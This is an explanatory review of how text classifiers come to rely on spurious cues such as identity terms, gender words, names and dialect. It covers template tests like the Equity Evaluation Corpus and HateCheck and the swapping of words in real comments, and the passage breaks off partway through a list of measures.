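# Spurious correlations in text classifiers: evidence that they rely on gender terms, identity words and other irrelevant cues

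## What a spurious correlation is and when a classifier relies on one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to text. Websites use text classifiers to flag rude comments, companies use them to measure how customers feel about a product, and researchers have built some that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled. A large language model can also classify text when a user describes the labels in a prompt.

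A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that does not come from what the label should measure. A cue is any word, phrase or surface pattern that a classifier might use to predict a label. For example, a popular director's name may appear mostly in positive reviews, and the word "gay" mostly in comments that readers marked as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Classifiers often learn these associations from their training examples. A classifier relies on a cue if its output changes because the cue is present.

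### How a classifier learns the wrong rule

The simplest text classifiers count words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) illustrates this with a model that gives every word in the vocabulary a numerical weight. The model adds up the weights of the words in a text, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities get further from the labels people gave. Training has no separate step to check whether a word expresses an opinion or merely appears alongside opinions.

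Consider eight invented film reviews, in which Marlow is a director.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Marlow at her best, a joy | positive |
| Loved it, pure Marlow | positive |
| Marlow again, funny and warm | positive |
| Tense, clever, very Marlow | positive |
| Dull from start to finish | negative |
| The plot makes no sense | negative |
| I walked out halfway | negative |
| Badly acted and far too long | negative |

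The rule that a review is positive if it praises the film labels all eight correctly, and so does the rule that a review is positive if it contains "Marlow". Training gives the name the largest weight. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every review a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first adjustment raises a word's weight by 0.5 for every positive review that contains it and lowers it by 0.5 for every negative one. "Joy", "loved" and "clever" each end up at 0.5, "dull" at −0.5, and "Marlow", which occurs in four positive reviews, at 2. The model now labels all eight reviews correctly, but it also gives "Dull, even for Marlow" a sum of 1.5 and so an 82% probability of being positive.

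For most classifiers in the research literature, developers take a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and train it further on labelled examples. The aim is still to lower the loss, so the classifier can still come to rely on a spurious correlation. This can happen even without any change to the weights, when a user puts a few labelled examples into a prompt. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) reports experiments of this sort with the language model GPT-3. When a punctuation mark or short phrase matched the label perfectly in the prompt's examples, the model did much better on new texts that fitted the pattern than on texts that broke it. Adding more examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, as did using labels such as "Positive" instead of "1".

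Developers normally check a classifier on a test set, a portion of the labelled data they hold back from training. They usually choose it at random, so it contains the same spurious correlations as the training data and does not expose a classifier that relies on them. If every Marlow review in the collection is positive, every Marlow review in the test set is too, and the name rule scores as well as the praise rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the effect with pictures of stars and moons. In their training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Their network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Collecting more data from the same source does not fix this, because the new data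 will contain the same pattern.

A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation can lose much of its accuracy on real text when that correlation changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to predict whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful. They arranged the training data so that only 30% of favourable reviews were labelled helpful and only 30% of unfavourable ones unhelpful. Accuracy fell steeply as they raised both percentages in the test data, and at 80% it was worse than chance.

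### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers and classifies their objections to such correlations. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation would not hold in new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful and in 18% that a person would not use it (a paper could raise several objections). Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. For text classifiers it is enough to distinguish three meanings: the cue does not cause the label, the association fails in other data, or using the cue is unwanted on moral or legal grounds.

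A toy example in *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) fits both of the first two meanings. In a set of restaurant reviews, praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. The probability that a pizza review is positive is then (1 + α)/2, so when α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence would not change its sentiment, so the word does not cause the label. The association also reverses among people who prefer sushi, because α is then negative. Eisenstein argues more generally that non-causal associations tend to be unreliable too, because word frequencies change more readily than word meanings from one collection of texts to another.

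Spurious correlations can be reliable. Bell and Wang point out that some minority groups attract so much abuse online that mentions of them are consistently associated with toxicity. The mention does not make a comment toxic, but the association may well hold in the next dataset. A classifier that uses it will penalise harmless comments about those groups, which is a reason to avoid using it even if it is stable. Similarly, most nurses are women, so "she" is a fairly dependable clue that a biography belongs to a nurse. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found that the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their occupation correlated with the existing gender imbalance in that occupation. A recruiting tool that used such a classifier could make the imbalance worse.

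Marlow's name does not cause good reviews and will mislead a classifier when Marlow makes a bad film, but nobody objects to the correlation on moral grounds. "Amazing" does express approval, yet it misleads a classifier when the writer is being sarcastic. For reasons like this, Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label should count as spurious in tasks that require understanding language. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this proposal goes both too far and not far enough. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the word pairs and then fail on "not very good". Removing every correlation between word combinations and labels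 as well would leave the model nothing to learn.

Eisenstein raises the related objection that the absence of a correlation proves little. Suppose that half of all positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of all negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in both classes, even though swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any of these sentences. Deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task that word counts alone can't provide.

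### Irrelevant cues and insufficient cues

Much of the confusion about spurious correlations comes from using the term for two kinds of cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that matter but are not enough to determine it. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant. Negation is the standard example of a cue that matters. It comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "The shop opens on Sunday" and "The shop does not open on Sunday" contradict each other, and a reader could not tell this if the "not" were blanked out. But "The shop does not open at night" also contains "not" and does not contradict "The shop opens on Sunday".

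Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities, both of them about the correct label and not about any model's output:

- The probability of necessity is P(the label would no longer be *y* if another word replaced the cue | the cue is present and the label is *y*).
- The probability of sufficiency is P(the label would become *y* if someone put the cue in | the cue is absent and the label is not *y*).

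For sentiment labels, a film title such as "Titanic" has a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency close to zero. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency. The spuriousness of a cue can be defined as one minus its probability of sufficiency, though researchers who use this definition admit that it makes nearly every word in a language spurious to some degree.

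The right test depends on whether the cue should affect the output. If the cue is irrelevant, a tester can swap the word and check whether the output changes. Changing a cue like negation should change the output, so the tester has to keep the cue and vary the rest of the text, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first does not imply the second. RoBERTa classified 93.6% of the pairs correctly when they came from the same collection as its training data, and 56.2% when they came from a hand-built set called HANS. Both sets contain the shared-word cue, but HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so the lower accuracy cannot be attributed to reliance on shared words alone.

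Identity terms are words that name a demographic group or mark someone as belonging to one. Like film titles in reviews, they usually don't affect the correct label. For example, "My neighbour is Muslim" and "My neighbour is Lutheran" are equally harmless, so a toxicity classifier should score them alike.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turned this expectation into a definition. Let *Z* be the property that should not matter, such as the religion a comment mentions, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have read if *Z* had the value *z* and all else had stayed the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

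*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′.

A classifier does not rely on a cue if its output stays the same when only the cue changes. The usual test compares its outputs on a matched pair, two texts that differ only in the cue. A matched pair only approximates a real change in the cue, because someone who had seen a Hugh Grant romance instead of an Adam Sandler comedy would have written a different review, not just changed the actor's name.

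Nobody can observe the review that person would have written, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for observed data, which depends on how the labels arose. If the writer already had the label in mind, as with a star rating, the classifier's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of *Z* among texts with the same correct label. If readers gave the label after seeing the text, as with helpfulness votes, and some common cause links *Z* to the label, the outputs must have the same distribution for every value of *Z* across all texts, regardless of label. When *Z* is sex or race, these conditions are the fairness criteria called equalised odds and demographic parity, respectively. A classifier can satisfy the condition that applies and still give different outputs for the two texts in a matched pair.

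Invariance can also make a classifier ignore useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A helpfulness classifier that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that extra detail, even if it would be useful in every dataset.

### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

A correlation between a cue and a label in the training data is a reason to suspect that a classifier uses the cue, but it does not show that it does. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, examined SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They counted 2,368 training pairs with the word "nobody" and the label "contradiction", against 13 with the word and any other label. Finding out whether a classifier trained on SNLI relies on "nobody" requires testing that classifier.

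In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured both correlation and reliance for ten patterns in MNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs. Each pattern correlated with a label. They used a language model to rewrite examples, removing each pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of its label were ten times higher with the pattern than without it.

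The results also varied by task. On two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 correlated patterns in this way, and BERT relied on none of them. On CivilComments, a collection of website comments with toxicity labels, both models relied on all ten patterns when the edits removed them jointly. Six of the ten contained identity terms. Joint removal can overstate a single pattern's effect, and in a stricter test of single patterns, BERT met the standard for reliance on nine of the ten.

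A classifier can also keep relying on a word after researchers weaken its measured correlation with a label. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples to weaken thousands of associations between single words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data still made fewer errors where a word had its usual label. This may be partly because pairs of words still carried the old associations, some of which the reweighting had strengthened.

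### Texts about a group and texts by its members

A classifier can treat a group unfairly because of what people write about it or because of how its members write. Research on toxicity detection has found both, and *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reviews them as separate problems. When a comment mentions Black people, a tester can create a matched pair by swapping that identity term for another. A comment in African American English may contain no identity term, and its dialect affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout. The tester must then rewrite the whole text to create a matched pair, and it is harder to be sure that only the dialect has changed.

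There is substantial evidence that text classifiers are biased by dialect. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Reward models, a newer kind of model that scores a chatbot's answers during its training, have a related problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that their accuracy in matching human preferences was on average 4% lower on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. These findings do not show that a classifier reacts to the word "Black", and a classifier that passes every test with swapped identity terms may still do badly on dialect.

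### Where the correlations come from

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, trace bias in language models to several stages of building them, including the choice of texts. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, so "horror" correlates with high ratings. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, treat the excess of identity terms in abusive comments as the same kind of selection effect.

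Annotators, who label the data, are another source of spurious correlations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In natural language inference, annotators also wrote many of the sentences, and they often produced a contradiction simply by negating the sentence they were given.

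A classifier can also inherit associations, such as a link between doctors and male pronouns, from pretrained word representations, the numerical encodings of words learned in earlier training on general text. These associations can matter even when the classifier has seen no labelled examples. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which large language models guessed occupations from biographies with the names and pronouns removed. When the researchers then inserted a first name, the models recognised an occupation more often if the name's apparent gender fitted the stereotype.

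Finally, some correlations in the data also exist in the world. Wang and Culotta note that ethnic terms appear in toxic comments partly because people harass ethnic groups. A representative sample labeled by careful annotators would still contain that association. Training can then turn a small difference in the data into a larger one in the predictions, which Shah and colleagues call overamplification.

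Four questions therefore apply to any evidence about a cue. The first is whether the cue correlates with the label in the data. The second is whether the model uses the cue, which usually takes an experiment on the text or the training data to find out. The third is where the correlation came from. The fourth is whether using the cue does harm, which depends on who is using the classifier and what happens to the people whose texts it misclassifies.

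## Template sentences that differ in one identity word

Researchers test identity terms on a large scale with templates, which are sentences with a slot, such as "[person] feels angry". Filling the slot with "my son" and then "my daughter" gives a matched pair, and a handful of templates with a few dozen words yields thousands of sentences. The tester needs only the classifier's scores, so the method also works on commercial systems whose training data and weights are secret.

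### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

A widely used collection of this kind is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. It contains 8,640 English sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "[person] feels [emotion]" and "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]". The other four have only the person slot and express no emotion, as in "I saw [person] in the market" and "[person] has two children".

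The person slot has 60 possible fillers. Twenty are noun phrases in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", "my daughter" and "my son", or "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other forty are first names, with ten each for African American women (such as Latoya), African American men (Jamel), European American women (Heather) and European American men (Frank). Each emotion slot can be filled with any of 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The seven emotional templates therefore produce 1,200 sentences each (60 × 20), and the four neutral templates produce 60 each.

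Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus as a hidden test in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition to predict emotions in tweets. Fifty teams made 219 submissions, each of which scored tweets from 0 to 1 on one of five measures: the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is. The organisers told the teams to run their systems on a second test set but revealed what it was only after the competition, so nobody could prepare for it.

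### From one sentence pair to a test result

The template "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]" gives two sentences that should be equally sad when the emotion is "heartbreaking" and the person is "my mom" in one and "my dad" in the other. If a system scored the sadness of the "my mom" sentence at 0.74 and the "my dad" sentence at 0.71 (invented numbers), the difference, always the woman's score minus the man's, would be 0.03.

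The other nine pairs of noun phrases give nine more differences for the same template and emotion word. First names do not come in natural pairs, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the scores for all the female names and subtracted the average for all the male names. This brings the total to 11 differences for each combination of template and emotion word. There are 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 combinations, counting the neutral templates once each, so each system has 1,584 gender comparisons. It has 144 race comparisons, because each combination gives only one, between the average for the 20 African American names and the average for the 20 European American names.

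A paired t-test then checks whether the differences average out to zero. It computes

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *d* is the mean difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is their number. A large *t*, positive or negative, is unlikely if the true mean difference is zero. The usual standard is a probability below 0.05. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each submission, and at that standard about 22 of them would come out significant by chance alone. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests and required a probability below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

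### Results by emotion

The table gives the number of submissions with a significant difference in each direction, and the number with none.

| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No gender difference | African American names higher | European American names higher | No race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
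| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that 75% to 86% of submissions, depending on the task, consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. Which gender scored higher varied. Most systems with a significant difference gave higher anger and joy scores to sentences about women, and higher fear scores to sentences about men. The race results were more uniform. Most submissions gave sentences with African American names higher scores on anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher scores on joy and valence. Both patterns resemble common stereotypes.

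The differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, though the largest gap on any single pair was 0.34. A difference of 0.03 would rarely change the label of a clearly angry message. But it could matter in a customer service queue that puts the angriest callers first, because small differences can change the order of callers with similar scores.

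On the four neutral templates, only 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant gender difference, but that subset has just 44 comparisons, so the test is much weaker. The average gaps were often larger than on the full corpus, which suggests that a gendered word has more influence when the sentence has no emotion word.

### Consistency and size

A t-test detects whether differences go in a consistent direction, so a tiny difference can be statistically significant when a larger one is not. If a system scored women's sentences 0.005 higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.02, *t* over 1,584 pairs would be about 10, above the corrected threshold of about 3.9. With the same average difference and a standard deviation of 0.06, *t* would be 3.3. This second system would count as having no significant bias, although replacing "mom" with "dad" would typically move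 its score about three times as far.

Something similar happened in the competition. On the four emotion tasks, submissions with no significant gender difference had average gaps of 0.040 to 0.049, whether the woman's or the man's sentence scored higher. Submissions with a significant difference had average gaps of 0.008 to 0.025. On valence, the two groups had gaps of similar size. The submissions without a significant difference were not fair, because their scores changed considerably when the gendered word changed, though not in a consistent direction. They therefore relied on the cue in the sense used here. Most of them also did poorly on real tweets.

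On the valence task, the distance between a single system's most positive and most negative differences reached 0.57 for gender and 0.15 for race. These figures do not show that the systems were less sensitive to names than to words like "aunt", because each race comparison is between two averages over 20 names, while most gender comparisons are between two single sentences. Averaging cancels out the effects of individual names. First names also convey more than race, which makes the race results harder to interpret.

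### What the word-only baseline suggests

The competition results do not show where the associations came from, but there is a hint in the results of one system. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline used only single words as features and was trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It gave higher scores to sentences with European American names on all four emotions and to sentences with African American names on valence. Most submissions showed the same pattern on joy but the opposite pattern on anger, fear, sadness and valence.

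A model trained only on the competition's labelled tweets did not show the common pattern of linking African American names to negative emotions. The pattern therefore probably came from other resources that many teams had added, such as lists of emotional words and pretrained representations of text.

The evidence for this is weak. The baseline's race differences had a range of less than 0.002, so their direction may mean little. The teams also used different learning methods, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad caution that the choice of method can strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in the training data. A firm answer would require training the same system with and without the extra resources. The baseline's gender differences were much larger, with a range of 0.09 to 0.2 depending on the task. It gave men higher scores on anger, fear and sadness, and women higher scores on valence, so the tweets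 themselves evidently contained some gender associations.

### Queer identities in sentiment tools

The Equity Evaluation Corpus covers two genders and two racial groups. In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) adapted ten of its templates to queer identities. A news article prompted the study by reporting that sentiment tools gave lower scores to sentences with certain identity terms, according to *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Ungless's summary for general readers. They combined 30 terms for trans status, sexuality and gender into phrases such as "this bisexual man", which gave 29,472 sentences, and ran these through six tools. Three are neural network tools sold by Google, Amazon and IBM. The other three, LIWC, VADER and AFINN, look up words in lists with sentiment labels.

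Ungless and colleagues expected all the tools to rate queer identities more negatively than others, but only LIWC did. On a scale from −1 to 1, Google's average score was −0.218 for queer identities and −0.246 for the rest, and IBM's averages were −0.409 and −0.444. Amazon's tool was also less confident that sentences about queer people were negative. A higher score is still an error if it comes from a word that expresses no sentiment. If a mental health service used such a tool to set priorities, people whose messages received inflated scores could wait longer for help.

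Scores also differed between queer identities, which the overall averages did not show. Google scored sentences about queer women at −0.250 and those about queer men at −0.201. IBM scored sentences about transgender men and women at −0.510, but those about queer people described as cisgender at −0.445.

LIWC measures the share of a sentence's words that are emotional, so each extra neutral word lowers that share. Sentence length accounted for 22.5% of the variation in its scores. Sentences about queer people tend to be longer because writers usually have to state a queer identity but can leave a straight one unstated. The meaning of the identity terms had little to do with LIWC's lower scores, since its word list marks none of them as negative. Other template tests can have the same problem, because replacing "this person" with "this transgender bisexual woman" changes the length of a sentence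 as well as the identity it mentions.

Some terms skewed the tools' scores because of the ordinary words inside them. Google's and Amazon's tools gave inflated scores to "same gender loving", a term that some Black people use for attraction to their own gender, probably because of the word "loving". VADER and AFINN list "loving" as positive, along with the "spirit" in "two-spirit", a Native American term for a third gender.

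Google's score did not change when a sentence included "gay", "straight", "queer" or "asexual". Some terms also had no effect on Amazon's score, though not the same ones. Ungless and colleagues suspect that the companies had given their tools a list of terms to ignore. Rarer terms such as "demisexual" still changed the scores, so a test with only the best-known words would have missed the problem. Ignoring a term can also remove useful context. "Sickening" is high praise in some queer communities, and a tool that ignores the identity term is less likely to recognise this.

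### HateCheck

The sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus have no correct scores. If the two sentences in a pair receive different scores, at least one score must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short texts, each labelled hateful or non-hateful. The texts form 29 tests, which the researchers chose after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Most texts come from templates that name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The non-hateful texts resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five people checked the label of every text, and the researchers removed 173 texts because of disagreements over them or over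 others from the same template.

Röttger and colleagues trained one BERT model on tweets collected by Davidson and another on tweets collected by Founta. They tested both models and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of texts each labelled correctly.

| Texts | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
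| Neutral, such as "I live with two [identity]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Positive, such as "I love [identity]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets labelled nearly four fifths of the neutral statements as hateful. SiftNinja made no mistakes on them, but only because it labelled almost nothing as hateful. Identity terms may not explain all of the BERT model's false alarms, because it also wrongly flagged 72% of insults to individuals, such as "You make me sick", which name no group. But "I live with two [identity]" contains nothing hostile, so the identity term is the most likely cause when the model flags that sentence.

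HateCheck also has the same 421 texts for each group, so results can be compared directly between groups. The Davidson model labelled 35% of them correctly when they named women and 69% to 74% when they named any other group. The Founta model did worst on texts about disabled people, labelling 37% correctly. Most of the 421 texts are hateful, so the models' errors here were mainly failures to recognise hate against women and disabled people, respectively. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference in their results probably comes from the training data.

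Perspective's accuracy was almost the same for every group, between 79.6% and 80.8%, but it flagged 46% of the positive statements. A classifier that treats "I love Muslims" and "I love women" as equally hateful passes any test that swaps one identity term for another, even if those terms trigger it. Detecting this reliance requires a version of the sentence with no identity term, such as "I love gardeners".

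*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten other languages. It has 27 tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Language models on the same sentences

Large language models make far fewer mistakes on HateCheck than these older classifiers. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four recent models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on harmless ones) of 0.953 to 0.966. Despite these scores, changing only the identity term reversed the classification of some hateful templates, so that a model labelled an attack on one group hateful and the same attack on another group harmless. This happened with 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9%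 for MiniMax, although the margin of error for MiniMax extends to zero.

The evidence from the Equity Evaluation Corpus is weaker. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models to rate the intensity of the emotion in each sentence from 1 to 100. Llama 3.1 rated women's emotions higher than men's by an average of 0.9 to 3.3 points, depending on the emotion. Mistral also rated women higher, by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and Phi-3.5's gaps were all below 0.6 points. TinyLlama, the smallest model, rated men higher on anger, fear and sadness. The models shared no pattern for race. Phi-3.5 rated sentences with African American names slightly higher on every emotion, while Mistral rated those with European American names higher.

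Many of these gaps could be noise. Kumar and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so the model drew each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the likeliest candidates, according to its own probabilities. The same sentence can then receive a different rating each time. They compared group averages but, unlike Kiritchenko and Mohammad, did not test the paired differences.

A single word can account for most of the difference between such averages. TinyLlama's anger ratings were 4.3 points higher for European American names than for African American names, but the gap falls to less than one point without the word "displeasing", for which the averages were 80.2 and 43.9. A tester could separate the effect of a name from random variation by always taking the model's most likely answer, or by running each sentence many times and comparing the gap between names with the variation between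 runs.

Differences are easier to interpret when a test also includes a person of unstated gender. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which language models, including GPT-5-mini, are given the same caption about a woman, a man and a person of unstated gender, and must say which emotions the person feels. If the answers for the man match those for the person of unstated gender and the answers for the woman differ, the word "woman" changes the output.

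### Does rewording a template change the result?

The main objection to template tests is that their results depend on arbitrary choices of wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They trained a RoBERTa model on the valence data from the 2018 competition and ran it on the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The model gave men significantly higher scores on six templates, with no significant difference on the seventh. They then wrote 40 new versions of the templates, for example turning "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]" into "My exchange with [person] was [emotion]".

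The category changed in 13 of the 40 versions. In nine, a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, and in three a new one appeared. Only one version reversed the direction, from men to women. Scores were still higher for men in 28 of the 40 versions, so the direction of the bias was fairly stable for this model. A change of category can also exaggerate the effect of rewording, because results just above and just below the threshold may be almost the same size. Some versions also changed more than the wording. One replaced "[person] feels [emotion]" with "[person] is dealing with a [emotion] situation", which takes its emotion words from a different list.

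Results for other tasks changed more when the templates were reworded. In natural language inference, a model should judge that "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man bought a bagel". Seshadri and colleagues measured how much more often their model gave this neutral answer for women than for men. The difference was −0.114 with the original active sentences and 0.175 with passive ones, so the apparent bias changed direction. When they reworded the toxicity templates of Dixon and colleagues, the total gap between identity terms in false alarm rates fell by 25% and the total gap in rates of missed toxicity rose by 127%, though the false alarm total remained larger.

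Rewording can also change which model looks less biased, which matters to a company that chooses a model by its bias score. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that negating the verb in similar inference sentences, as in "The doctor did not buy a bagel", cut one model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4 and reversed its ranking relative to RoBERTa.

These findings limit what a template score can support, but the pairs still count as evidence. If a classifier without random variation scores "My daughter feels devastated" lower than "My son feels devastated", the swapped word caused the difference in that sentence. A different result for a reworded pair means the effect depends on context. The critics have shown that a few templates are a poor basis for ranking models or for a general statement such as "this model favours men". The 1,584 comparisons per system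 in the 2018 study do not solve this, because they share 11 templates and a short list of words, and the t-test treats them as independent. Selvam and colleagues recommend more varied sentences and a measure of uncertainty in place of a single number. HateCheck, which started with 460 templates, is closer to that advice than the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

### Artificial sentences and short word lists

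Template sentences such as "The situation makes my aunt feel gloomy" are unlike most of what people write. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in which templates give precise control over wording but lack the variety of natural language. A classifier may behave differently on a long post with slang, spelling mistakes and several clues to the writer's meaning. An identity term could have a weaker effect in such a post because more words bear on the label. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the effect could also be stronger, since a real text may contain several gendered words.

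Ungless and colleagues defend artificial sentences on the grounds that natural ones would introduce differences in slang and dialect between communities. It would also be hard to find comparable real texts about people who call themselves "gay", "same gender loving" and "demisexual". Careful writing can also deal with part of the objection. Five people checked each of HateCheck's 3,901 original texts and could mark it as unrealistic. Only 23 texts were marked, each by one person.

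The word lists also leave out some groups. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has ten pairs of noun phrases, all for women and men, and no terms for non-binary people or for racial groups other than the two it covers, though more were planned. HateCheck covers seven groups but no combinations of them, although one of Röttger and colleagues' interviewees said that the abuse she received as a black woman was both racial and gendered. The choice of words can affect the result even when the list is long. When Selvam and colleagues repeatedly drew a random tenth of the occupations in their inference test, the bias scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking often changed.

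A longer list of identity terms helps only if testers think to include the ones a classifier handles badly. HateCheck warns that a good result on one of its tests rules out a particular weakness but does not establish a general strength. The same limit applies to the 30 terms in Ungless and colleagues' list, and they acknowledge that people keep adopting new ones. Still, templates let testers check a term before it appears often enough in real text to measure a classifier's error rate on it.

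## Swapping names and identity words in real text

Template sentences are unlike most real writing, so researchers also change a word or two in real comments, news sentences or patient records. The edited text keeps the slang, spelling mistakes and context of the original. Researchers don't need labels for this test, because they compare the same classifier's outputs for two versions of a text.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on comments from another internet forum. They replaced identity terms in the test comments, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim", with other identity terms and averaged the absolute change in score, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|. On harmless comments of at most ten tokens, the average change was 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. On harmless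 template sentences it was 0.180, so the effect was somewhat weaker in real text.

Toxic texts showed the opposite pattern, with a larger average change in real comments (0.241) than in templates (0.061). Some real comments are insulting only because of the group they name, so part of that larger change may be correct behaviour.

### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Names of real people can affect a classifier in the same way as identity terms. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reports that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, although both express the same hostility.

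To measure such differences, they collected 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. Every comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They compiled a list of controversial people based on how often Wikipedia users edited each person's page, then replaced the pronoun with each name on the list. Starting from comments that already named someone would have skewed the sample towards what people say about that person.

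Let *f*(*x*) be the score of comment *x* with its pronoun, and *f*(*xₙ*) its score with the name *n*. Prabhakaran and colleagues define four measures:

- Score sensitivity is the average of *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*) over all comments. Each name has its own value, which is positive if the name raises scores.
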